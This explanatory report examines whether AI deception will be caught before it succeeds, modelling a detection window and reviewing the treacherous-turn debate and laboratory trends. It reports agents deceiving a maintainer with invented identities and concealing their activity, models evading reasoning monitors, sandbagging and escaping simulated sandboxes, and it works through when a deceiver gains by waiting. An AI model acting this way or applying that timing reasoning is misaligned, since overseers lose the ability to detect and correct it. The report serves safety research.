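# Will AI deception be caught before it succeeds? The trends that would confirm or refute a usable window

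## What is the window, and when would it be usable?

AI deception occurs when an AI system leads the people overseeing it to believe something false, in pursuit of some outcome. Developers now give AI systems tasks that run for hours without a person following each step, and they rely on automated checks and the system's own account of its work. Some people in AI safety expect that if these systems start to deceive, their first attempts will be clumsy and overseers will catch them. Developers would then have a period in which to study the failures and fix their causes before any system could deceive them undetected. That period is the window. The claim has two parts, both about dates: that the window will exist, and that it will be long enough to use.

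### What counts as deception

Most disputes over the definition of deception are about intent. Philosophers have usually held that a deceiver must mean to mislead, but nobody can yet verify what a language model means to do, so *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines deception by its effects. A system's signal, such as a sentence or a test report, is deceptive if the receiver comes to believe something at odds with what the system takes to be true, acts reasonably given that belief, and so brings the system some actual or possible benefit. The benefit can be any progress towards whatever the system was pursuing. The receiver can be a person, a test or another AI system. The receivers who matter for the window are overseers, meaning anyone who can approve, correct or stop what the system does.

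Plain error is not deception in this sense. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, give the example of a model that assures a user that a supplement is a well-proven treatment for anxiety. The model could give this same answer for any of three reasons. It may lack the facts and fill the gap with a plausible sentence, it may have learned that the evidence is mixed but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. Shi and colleagues call only the last of these strategic deception, and they ask for evidence that the system has an objective, that it represents misleading the user as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose its words for that reason. Chen and colleagues suggest signs that an outside observer can check: whether the false statement becomes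 more likely when it benefits the system, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether it changes what the receiver does. An invented citation that happens to impress one reader doesn't meet that standard.

A system can also break its instructions without deceiving anyone. Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic judged some of the behaviour reckless but found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight.

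The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, had a different experience in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented online identities to pressure a human maintainer into approving the code, and when someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive, and its behavior meets all of the definitions of deception above. The attempt failed because the maintainer refused to approve the code.

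One of Anthropic's incidents is harder to classify as deception or error. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. This was a bad and rather convenient mistake if the model's internal state matched what it wrote, and closer to a lie if it didn't. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found only weak signs that some of the statements were inconsistent with that state or more confident than it. Any count of deceptions will have to deal with ambiguous cases like this, and leaving them out will change the date of the first deception.

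It also matters who set the deception up. When researchers instruct or tempt a model to deceive, they learn that it can, but not whether it otherwise would. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a trade body's summary of AISI's findings, in December 2025 models could deliberately underperform in tests ("sandbagging") when prompted to, but AISI had caught none doing so unprompted. The July incident falls between the laboratory and ordinary use. The deception was spontaneous and its targets were real people, but it arose in a test for which AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters for cyberattacks. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and it cannot yet tell how far the agent understood that its actions were real.

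### How overseers look for it

Overseers cannot read everything that AI systems produce, so they use monitors. A monitor is a person or a program that reviews what a system does or writes and flags misconduct. Very often the monitor is itself an AI model, and METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes such monitors as already in use at AI companies, outside testing organisations and governments. (METR is one of those outside testers.)

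Some monitors see only a system's actions. Others also read its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many current models write before they answer or act. This can help because a model planning to fake a result may write the plan down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. But researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI, among others, warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this method misses some misbehaviour and that the property it depends on may be fragile. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, monitors can also look at a model's internal computations and the messages that AI systems send one another.

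Tests before release are the other main source of warning, but they are complicated by evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that once a model is good enough at noticing oversight and working around it, testers should expect a clean result whether or not the model is trustworthy.

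### The window as a gap between two dates

Deception is detectable if the oversight in place at the time identifies it as deception, and effective if it achieves its aim before that happens. Both terms depend on the oversight in use, so the same act could be effective at one company and detectable at another.

Take one kind of deception and call it k. Let D be the date on which overseers first reliably detect deception of kind k, and E the date on which deception of that kind first succeeds against the oversight in use. The window is the difference:

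W = E − D

The response time, R, runs from the warning to a working remedy. The window is usable only if W is greater than R.

D requires reliable detection, so one lucky catch doesn't establish it. Neither does a monitor that flags everything, which would catch every deception but be useless. The measure in *Monitoring Monitorability* therefore combines the share of bad cases that a monitor flags with the share of innocent cases that it lets pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 records in a million contain deception, and that a monitor flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 95 deceptions and raises 9,999 false alarms. Whether that counts as reliable detection depends on whether anyone has the staff to read about ten thousand alerts. By this standard, the July incident is weak evidence that anyone had reached D. AISI's general security monitoring noticed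 unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases and dependent on human vigilance.

R is also easy to underestimate. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the alert, but containment stops only one agent. R also includes the time needed to work out what happened, decide that it could happen again, build a better monitor or change the training, and put the change into use. The remedies AISI lists include monitoring that can block actions during a test and an audit of past tests, both of which would take longer than an hour.

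In an invented example, a company's coding agents sometimes skip a security check and report that they ran it. On 1 March 2027 (D), the company's monitor begins to catch these false reports reliably. If the oversight doesn't change, the first false report to slip past it and get unsafe code released would come on 1 December 2027 (E), so the window is nine months. The company needs two months to reproduce and understand the behaviour, one month to agree on a remedy and three months to build and deploy it, so R is six months. The remedy is in place on 1 September, three months before E, so the window is usable.

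In this example, E is the date on which the deception would have succeeded if the company had done nothing. The company responds in order to delay that success, so if it responds well, the deception may not succeed on date E.

### Three ways the window can fail

If a false report in the example had already slipped through on 1 November 2026, four months before the monitor caught its first, E would come before D and the window would be minus four months. The March catch would still be useful, but it would no longer be a warning of something ahead. The extreme version of this failure is Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while weak and acts against its makers only once it can succeed.

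The order in which people discover events can hide it. Anthropic disclosed three of its four break-ins on 30 July 2026. The fourth happened in January but came to light only in August, because a first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. These break-ins were not deceptions, but if they had been, finding the fourth would have moved E back to January, months before the company knew of any such case. Later searches can move E earlier but never later.

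If E stays at 1 December 2027 but the remedy takes eleven months instead of six, the company finishes on 1 February 2028. That is two months too late, even though the company worked on the right problem throughout the window. Something like this can happen even when a risk is familiar, because old decisions stay in force while the models change. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier generations of models, and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Since nobody will know R or E exactly in advance, a plan that needs the whole window is a poor one. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already reflects a similar caution. It requires developers to build safety margins into their decisions about acceptable risk, according to Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception in AI systems.

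Finally, people may not believe the warning. Suppose the company's engineers attribute the March catches to a quirk of the test and don't accept them as deception until 1 August. The six months of work then ends on 1 February 2028, just as late as before, even though R was short enough. If B is the time lost to disbelief, E − D must exceed B + R. A faster engineering team could shorten R but would do little to shorten B, which requires evidence that sceptics will accept.

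Some of the disbelief is reasonable. Much of the early evidence comes from honeypots, artificial situations that invite a model to misbehave. The experts AISI consulted for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 interviews with people in AI companies, government, NGOs and universities, disagree about whether behaviour in honeypots means anything. People who take a warning seriously can also misread it. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation, but after a fuller analysis it withdrew that reading and called the behaviour misaligned. Waiting for fuller analysis is also risky. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": acting early risks entrenching measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

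### Why there may be many windows

So far k has stood for a single kind of deception, but there are many. Shi and colleagues sort strategic deception by what the system misrepresents (seven categories, from facts about the world to its own goals), by method (stating falsehoods, omitting information, or framing true statements to mislead) and by audience (developers, evaluators or users). That makes 63 combinations, not all of them likely, and we have no reason to expect D and E to be the same for each. Of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed, all test for stated falsehoods, nine test for omission, and three touch on misleading framing. Overseers might therefore catch false statements reliably but have no D for true statements framed to mislead.

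Minor and serious deceptions also have separate windows. A false claim to have run a check and a false account of an attempt to sabotage safety research may both be fabrications, but a developer can miss a few false claims about checks without serious harm. A system might also try minor deceptions often and a serious one only once, so monitors would get most of their practice on the minor ones.

Detection also depends on the monitor. When Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the records of the break-ins, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A different set, which reads the chain of thought after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. AISI counts more than twenty ways in which current oversight could degrade, including a move to models that reason in internal states no person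 can read. A window could therefore close even if models got no better at deceiving.

Months are the natural unit for R, since people do the investigating and deciding. E may depend on when new models are released. Abilities and habits tend to change with a new model, and a fix made through training reaches users only in the next one. In Anthropic's simulated replication of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic is cautious about what a simulation can show. It therefore makes sense to measure the gap in model generations as well, as some laboratory studies of lead time do. If a window always lasts two generations, developers have a year when a new model arrives every six months, but only six months when one arrives every three. An eight-month investigation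 would fit in the first window but not the second.

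## Why might failed deception come before successful deception, or not?

Deceiving an attentive overseer is difficult, and few people do difficult things well on the first try, so an AI system's first lies should be bad ones. This assumes that the system will start lying before it can lie well. A system that waited until it expected to succeed would leave no clumsy attempts to find, even if its skill had grown gradually. Philosophers and AI researchers have disagreed about this for more than a decade, mostly based on thought experiments and comparisons with people.

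### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against expecting failed deception to come first. In his scenario, a driverless truck crashes, a military drone fires at civilians, and investigators blame poor judgement by the AI in control. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, so over the years everyone concludes from good data that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group builds a far more general system and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect. Its behaviour improves as its intelligence increases, so the researchers let it out. Once it is strong enough, it turns against them without warning, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

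The system in the story behaves well because good behaviour gets it out of the sandbox. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes Bostrom's point that friendly and unfriendly AIs both have this reason to behave well, so we can't tell them apart by watching them in the sandbox. The AI Alignment Forum entry *Treacherous Turn* adds a less sinister reason. A weak agent may get more from trading with others than it could take by force, and it will cooperate for as long as that remains true.

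Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly, and some of his variations count against a usable window. In one, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time the best way to do this is honestly, by giving useful answers and making money. Then the AI becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then there is no deception to catch, because the AI has no plan to hide. Afterwards it may need to hide the plan only briefly, until nobody can stop the AI.

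In another variation, the AI expects its makers to shut it down and build a successor with similar goals, so it deliberately malfunctions in an interesting and reassuring way. The engineers think they have learned from the failure and trust the successor more than they should. A developer who counted a catch like this as D (the first reliable detection) would wrongly conclude that a window had opened.

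All of this shows that a treacherous turn is possible. It doesn't show how likely one is, and Bostrom's critics went after that gap.

### The sordid stumble

Ben Goertzel, who works on building AI with general, human-like ability, reviewed Bostrom's book a year later in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). He accepted that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to think it especially likely. He suggested that researchers experiment on AIs well below human level to see under what conditions they turn on their makers, and whether their relationship with their makers makes a difference.

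Goertzel gives his reasons for optimism in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) and in a related journal paper, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*. His main claim, which he calls the Value Learning Thesis, is about an AI with little computing power to spare beyond what its tasks require. If people consistently teach it human values through real dealings with it, while its intelligence grows from below human level to about human level, Goertzel argues that it will very probably come to hold those values. He reasons that holding them is a simpler problem than faking them, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated".

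The claim applies only up to human level and only to models without spare computing power, but many current models have some they can use for a chain of thought.

In a "sordid stumble", an AI that lacks the values people would want reveals this through its behaviour before it becomes able to deceive them about it. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) coined the phrase in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* for Goertzel's view, which he had not named, because they needed a name for it in a risk model.

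Baum and colleagues divide Bostrom's story into stages to show where Goertzel disagrees. At low intelligence, the AI can do only simple, useful tasks, so its values make no practical difference. At intermediate intelligence, it realises that its values differ from those of its makers, that they would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on them, and that it can pretend to share their values. At high intelligence, it takes control. Goertzel, on their reading, doubts the intermediate stage. To get through it, an AI would have to learn that people object to some behaviour, and learn to fake a better one, before anyone had seen it behave that way.

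This goes further than Goertzel's essay, where he predicts that an AI whose teachers have raised it well will be honest. The sordid stumble is the claim that an AI with bad values will be a poor liar. Someone could easily accept one claim and reject the other.

The essay comes closer to describing a stumble in an argument it takes from the AI researcher Richard Loosemore. In this argument, an AI that took "maximize human happiness" to mean putting everyone on a dopamine drip would have to ignore nearly everything it knew about what people mean by happiness. A system that reasoned like that would also write a sonnet when told to stack some blocks, so it would fail simple tests long before it became dangerous. This is a good argument about systems that misunderstand their instructions. It is much weaker for a system that understands them but has a different goal, because that system would stack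 the blocks as told and pass the tests.

Baum and colleagues found the stumble much more plausible than the turn and weighted them 0.9 to 0.1, though they say they made these estimates with little effort, largely for illustration. They reasoned that the AIs of 2017 could learn to recognise faces but were nowhere near outwitting people. They expected bad behaviour to appear early enough to leave plenty of time to contain it, which amounts to predicting a usable window. Their premise is much weaker now, because the agent in AISI's July 2026 incident invented identities to put pressure on a human reviewer. Their remark that a poor liar can succeed when nobody is looking hard, and that even a good one can fail under scrutiny, has held up better.

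### Hubinger, Shah and Kokotajlo

In 2020, three AI safety researchers took the argument further in the comments on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post by one of them, Evan Hubinger. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Hubinger expected the advanced systems of that period to be so alike that either all of them would share their makers' aims or none would.

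Hubinger thought a warning shot for deception unlikely. Suppose the first advanced system is deceptive, its developers miss this during training, and they deploy it widely. Every copy would then be deceptive too, and the copies would be so similar that they could coordinate fairly easily and all turn on their users at once, in a way that nobody could reverse. No single copy would misbehave early and expose the others.

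Rohin Shah objected that this would require AI systems, taken together, to jump suddenly from barely managing any deception to coordinating a treacherous turn. He argued that the usual reasons to expect gradual progress in a single system also apply to all AI systems together. He agreed that a jump would mean fewer warnings, but he didn't see why similarity between systems would cause one.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the first takeover attempt could succeed without a sudden jump in any underlying ability. He distinguished between being able to take over the world, being able to deceive, and being able to tell whether a takeover would currently work. All three abilities could improve gradually, but a system might become good at deception and at judging its chances before it could take over. For some time it would know that an attempt would fail, so it would hide its intentions and wait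 until it was likely to succeed.

Shah asked why AI systems would save their deceptions for world takeover. An AI might, for example, trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money, and that would be a warning. Kokotajlo answered that the executive would find out and then try to recover the money, undo whatever the AI had done with it, or at least shut the AI down. An AI that foresaw this would have little reason to try. He allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that used the money to win legal rights, or one with a short-term goal it could reach before anyone noticed.

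Shah thought those exceptions were the normal case. He argued that people deceive one another all the time over small things, and everyone knows it, yet Kokotajlo's reasoning, applied to people, would imply that no one deceives anyone until they can take over the world. Kokotajlo thought people were a poor guide because their situation resembles a slow takeoff with many different kinds of AI, which he did not expect. Shah replied that people are, if anything, more alike than AI systems will be. They are near-copies of one another who grow up in similar environments, whereas AlphaFold (which predicts protein shapes) and the language model GPT-3 were trained on entirely different tasks. Hubinger's view now looks closer to right on this point, since developers run many copies of the same general-purpose model as agents.

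Kokotajlo then offered his own analogy, in which a ship's captain suspects that the crew might mutiny. The captain probably won't see a failed mutiny first, because the mutineers are smart enough to keep quiet until morale is low enough, the captain is unpopular enough and the plan is widely enough shared for them to win. This doesn't require a sudden change in anyone's competence or loyalty. The analogy works because the sailors know the consequences of failure and can judge the crew's mood fairly well. It is weaker on recruitment, because the captain might hear about any attempt to recruit a shipmate, while Hubinger's near-identical AI copies might not have to recruit anyone.

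Shah accepted the comparison for takeovers, and he and Kokotajlo agreed that an AI could attempt a takeover and succeed without any earlier AI having tried and failed. Shah didn't think this mattered much for predicting the future, but Kokotajlo did, because he had met people who were counting on failed takeovers as a warning. He called these failures "sordid stumbles", stretching a phrase that Baum and colleagues used for any behaviour that gave away bad values, even quite minor behaviour.

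Hubinger and Shah disagreed about whether lesser deceptions would come first, partly because they used the term "warning shot" differently. Hubinger meant a deployed model causing obvious harm in the real world, so deception discovered in a laboratory wouldn't count. He compared the difference to that between studying reactor meltdowns in a lab and having Chernobyl as an example. By default, he expected no such warning shot for deception. Shah, who was willing to count laboratory findings, thought Hubinger's expectation implausible unless progress came in a jump. He thought deceptions on the scale of embezzlement would very probably come first, and he gave rough probabilities for several levels of severity. He also expected a minor warning to make institutions much more cautious, while Kokotajlo expected a moderate increase in caution.

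In Shah's example of the executive who loses the company's money, people learn of the deception after it has worked. For that kind of deception, E (the first success) has already happened, so the window has closed or never opened. People could still treat the loss as a warning about worse kinds to come, but anyone who hopes to learn from deceptions of this sort is accepting that some will succeed.

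### What decides which comes first

A small model helps to show where the two sides part. Suppose a system keeps attempting one kind of deception. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. If an attempt fails, overseers recognise it as deception with probability d. If they don't, nothing changes and the system tries again. So each attempt ends the series with a success (probability p), ends it with a recognised failure (probability (1 − p)d), or leaves everything where it was. The chance that the series ends in a recognised failure is that outcome's share of the two possible endings:

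P(catch first) = (1 − p)d / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (p) | Catch comes first if d = 0.8 | Catch comes first if d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 2% |

If overseers recognise four in five failures (d = 0.8), raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the chance of an early catch from about 88% to 8%. At p = 0.9, recognising every failure (d = 1) would raise that chance only to 10%, because the formula reduces to 1 − p. Better monitoring helps much more if it makes attempts fail.

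The value of p depends partly on when the system chooses to act. Bostrom and Goertzel could agree on how good a system was at deception in every month and still disagree about when it would first try it. In a stumble, the system acts while p is low, because it doesn't know that it will fail or doesn't realise that anyone will object. In a treacherous turn, it waits until p is high. The dispute is therefore largely about how well systems judge their own chances before they try. If a system acts only when it believes it has a 90% chance of success, but its real chance is then 30%, overseers have a 65% chance of catching a failed attempt before one succeeds. If its belief is correct, their chance is back to 8%.

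How sure a system needs to be also depends on what it stands to lose. Let G be what it gains by succeeding, and L what it loses if overseers recognise the attempt, both compared with not trying. An attempt pays on average only if pG is greater than (1 − p)dL, which can be rearranged as:

(1 − p)d / p < G / L

The left-hand side is the odds that a system is caught before it succeeds. If the system judges its chances correctly and attempts deception only when the expected value is positive, those odds cannot exceed G/L.

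Suppose a coding agent could falsely report having run a test. If the lie works, the agent saves some effort, and if it doesn't, someone tells it to run the test. If the gain is three times the loss, lying can be worth the risk with up to a 75% chance of being caught early. At the other extreme is a system that would have a 95% chance of taking control if it waited. Acting now could raise that chance by at most 5 percentage points, while getting caught would reduce it to zero, so acting now is worth the risk only if the chance of being caught early is at most 5%.

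Shah's example of human deceivers and Kokotajlo's example of mutineers are compatible. People get caught in small lies because the penalties are usually mild and they misjudge their chances. Mutineers risked hanging, so they had good reason to wait.

Waiting is risky too. If a system expects its developer to replace it soon and gives itself only a 20% chance of succeeding later, acting now could raise its chance of success by up to 80 percentage points and lower it by at most 20. Acting now can then be the better choice even when the odds of being caught are nearly four to one. Replacing models frequently might therefore lead to earlier and clumsier attempts. Bostrom's deliberately malfunctioning AI is the exception, because it expects its successor to share its goals and so loses little by being replaced.

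Systems may not make this kind of calculation at all. A model that lies out of a habit it picked up in training will lie whether or not the moment is right, which makes a failed attempt more likely.

### When attempts affect one another

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same odds, which is unlikely in practice. One reason is that systems may improve between failures, though this is a serious problem mainly where oversight is already poor. Suppose p rises from 0.1 to 0.5 after one unrecognised failure and to 0.9 after another. With d = 0.1, the chance of an early catch drops from 47% to 13%. With d = 0.8, it drops only from 88% to 79%, because overseers usually recognise the first failure and the system gets little practice.

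Several copies of one model could also act at the same moment. If ten do, each with an independent 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. With d = 0.8, overseers will almost certainly recognise at least one failure too, but only at the same time as the success, so they have no time to respond. The copies may not be independent either. If they all rely on the same blind spot in a monitor, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and ten attempts will reveal little more than one. The simple formula leaves out this part of Hubinger's argument.

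After catching a deception, the developer may stop the model from deceiving, or may only train out the forms that its monitor recognises. In the second case, later attempts are more likely to succeed than the one that was caught.

Finally, the formula counts attempts, but the window is a length of time. At p = 0.1, the first success comes, on average, on the tenth attempt. If all copies of a model together make a thousand attempts a day, ten attempts take about 14 minutes. For the average wait to reach six months at that rate, p would have to be about one in 180,000. So the window can be uselessly short even with an 88% chance of an early catch. Rarer attempts leave much more time but give overseers fewer cases to learn from.

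### What each view predicts

Under both views, some low-stakes deceptions will be caught, so finding many clumsy small lies doesn't settle which view is right. The difference is in how the lies should change over time. If systems stumble, they will attempt small deceptions with little regard to the chance of success, and the share that succeed will rise slowly as their skill improves. If systems are learning to wait, their attempts will become concentrated where oversight is weak. Developers could test for this on the less capable systems that Goertzel had in mind by varying the strength of the monitoring and telling the model truthfully how strong it is. If a model misbehaves less only because it knows the monitoring is strong, it is judging its chances of success.

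A fall in the number of deceptions caught is harder to interpret. It would fit equally well with Goertzel's thesis that well-taught systems become honest and with Bostrom's story, in which the record keeps improving until the treacherous turn. It helps to compare the number with how well the same models deceive when researchers instruct them to. If that ability keeps rising while unprompted lies disappear from the record, the models may have become more honest or more selective about when they lie. The experiment with announced monitoring could help to distinguish the two.

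| Stakes | If systems stumble | If systems wait until they expect to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Low: a false report about a test | Frequent, crude lies that overseers catch whether monitoring is strong or weak | Some catches at first, then attempts mainly where monitoring is weak |
| Middle: fraud or serious damage | Visible failures, growing more serious over time | Few or no failures, and successes that people discover late if at all |
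| High: an attempt to take control | Bad values show early, or an attempt fails in public | No failed attempt before one that succeeds |

At the highest stakes, the absence of failed takeovers is weak evidence for either view. Shah and Kokotajlo both thought that a first attempt might succeed, and until that attempt, the world would look the same as one in which no AI wants to take over. The middle row is more informative if people eventually find out about successful deceptions. If Shah is right and progress is gradual, the worst known deception should become more serious over successive generations of models, from broken rules to fraud to physical damage. If Hubinger is right, there should still be no recorded deceptions that cause obvious harm in ordinary use, even as laboratories keep finding deception in their tests.

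## How much warning have laboratory tests given, and was it enough to act on?

In ordinary use, AI models, monitors and tasks all change at once, so a rise in undetected deception could have several causes. Laboratory researchers can keep the test and the monitor fixed while the models change, so they can put dates on a window, though only for rather artificial deception.

### How to measure a lead time

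Researchers run the same test, with the same monitor, on each new model. They note when a model first shows an ability that would help it deceive, and when one first uses that ability to get past the monitor. The lead time is the time between the two. Researchers usually tell the model to evade the monitor, because they could wait a very long time for it to try unprompted.

New models arrive only every few months, so the dates are imprecise. Suppose a January model lacks the ability, a May model has it but can't evade the monitor, and a September model can. The measured lead is four months, from May to September. But the ability emerged between January and May, and successful evasion between May and September, so the true lead could be anything from almost nothing to eight months. A measured lead of one model generation is therefore too imprecise to show whether the window was usable.

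Developers can't respond to a test until someone has run it and read the result, but a new model can do damage as soon as the developer's own staff start using it. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who warn that staff may get a model before anyone has finished testing it or built monitors suited to it. Developers then have less time to respond than the gap between two public releases.

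### The starting point

Early results were reassuring. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It contains five tests of whether a model can reason about and get around oversight, and eleven of whether it understands its own situation well enough to exploit it. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer doesn't share. None of the models they tested showed a concerning level of either ability.

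A year later, Jordan Taylor, first author of AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), said that, in his personal view, people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, for instance by reading their reasoning or because the systems admitted it. He also thought that oversight might be easier then than it would be in the future.

### Control over written reasoning

The best-documented series concerns chain-of-thought controllability, which is how often a model can alter its written reasoning as instructed while still doing the task. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test for it with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task takes a problem from an existing benchmark in science, coding or another subject and adds an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it entirely in lower case.

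Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists the 13 models the researchers tested, including several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, three of Anthropic's Claude models and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they evidently understood what the researchers wanted.

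Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning. Control fell when models reasoned for longer and when they had more reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In one small open model, it fell more than tenfold during that training. Control rose only slightly when the researchers told models that someone was monitoring them. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. It proposed the test as a "canary eval", an early warning that models were learning to shape or hide their reasoning, and promised to report the score for each new frontier model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

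Six months later, in September, OpenAI published the system card for its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. A system card is a developer's public account of how it tested a model. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and Astra in 60.9%.

OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length because short reasoning is easier to control. Otherwise, a model that merely wrote less would seem to have gained more control than it had. Because of this restriction, these three figures should not be treated as a single trend with the March range, which covers reasoning of all lengths.

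Astra's score looks less like a sudden leap when expressed as odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds rose from about 0.017 for GPT-5.5 to 0.19 for Sol and 1.56 for Astra, increasing about 11-fold and then about 8-fold. Someone who had seen only the first two scores and assumed another 11-fold increase would have predicted about 68% for Astra. Two points are a poor basis for a forecast, and it is easy to pick the right scale afterwards. Still, Sol's 16.1%, which looked close to the top of the range that OpenAI had found reassuring in March, was arguably a warning.

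The length of the lead depends on whether Sol's score counts as a warning. METR was already assessing Sol in June, and Astra began to reach customers in early September. If the threshold for a warning is 10%, Sol reached it, and the lead to Astra was about three months, or one generation. If the threshold is 20%, Astra was the first to reach it, and there was no lead. OpenAI's March study set no threshold, so the same three numbers can support either conclusion.

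OpenAI also tested evasion directly, since it is not the same as controllability. It gave Astra a coding task and a second, harmful task, and told it to complete the second without the monitor detecting it. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said Astra was the company's first model to get past monitors that read only its reasoning in such tests. Monitors that could see its actions did much better, but OpenAI still reports a "non-negligible" rate of evasion against its own internal monitors in some tests. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when told to, and said it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this covertly.

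In another test, Astra had to solve a maths problem while appearing to work on something else. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions, and had been told what to look for, caught it every time. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't hide complicated reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. By September 2026, then, E (the date of the first success) had arrived for monitors that see only the reasoning, but whether it had arrived for monitors that also see the actions depends on the task.

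The early-warning test worked in that its score rose. But the score didn't rise sharply until the model that first got past the monitors, which was too late for the sharp rise to serve as an early warning.

### Problems solved without written reasoning

A model doesn't need to control its written reasoning if it can manage without any. AISI therefore measures how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. It expresses difficulty as the time a student good at mathematics competitions would need, not the time the model takes.

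AISI's results appeared in December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, Astra solved problems that would take a student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had previously tested had got beyond problems that would take about 6 minutes.

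That is almost three doublings in a single model. Some of that increase may not be real. When Astra was released, AISI estimated 30 minutes and warned that the model might have seen some of the test problems in training. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside study that used a wider range of tasks, puts the figure between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely between 15 and 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. The same team had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

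Even at 15 minutes, the increase left no time to prepare. AISI's series includes no model at 10 or 12 minutes a few months before Astra. Such a model would have been the most useful warning if it had led people to check whether their monitors depended on written reasoning.

The 40-minute figure for school mathematics is hard to apply to deception, because a maths problem has all its facts on the page, while a deceiver has to keep track of what other people know and react when they do something unexpected. OpenAI found no successful evasion in cases where Astra couldn't do the task without writing out its reasoning, which suggests that longer schemes are still visible. But this limit is probably loose, because most of the written reasoning a scheme needs may look innocent to a monitor.

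### Escapes from a simulated sandbox

AISI's third measurement comes closest to dating E, because it counts successes against a monitor. Researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but had no access to their reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, did so in 32%.

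The 45% excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it tried in 36 of every 100 runs there and escaped unnoticed in about 16. Earlier models can't have escaped unnoticed in more than 15 of every 100 runs, however rarely they refused. Mythos 5.2 may therefore have escaped unnoticed in only a slightly larger share of its runs than some earlier models did.

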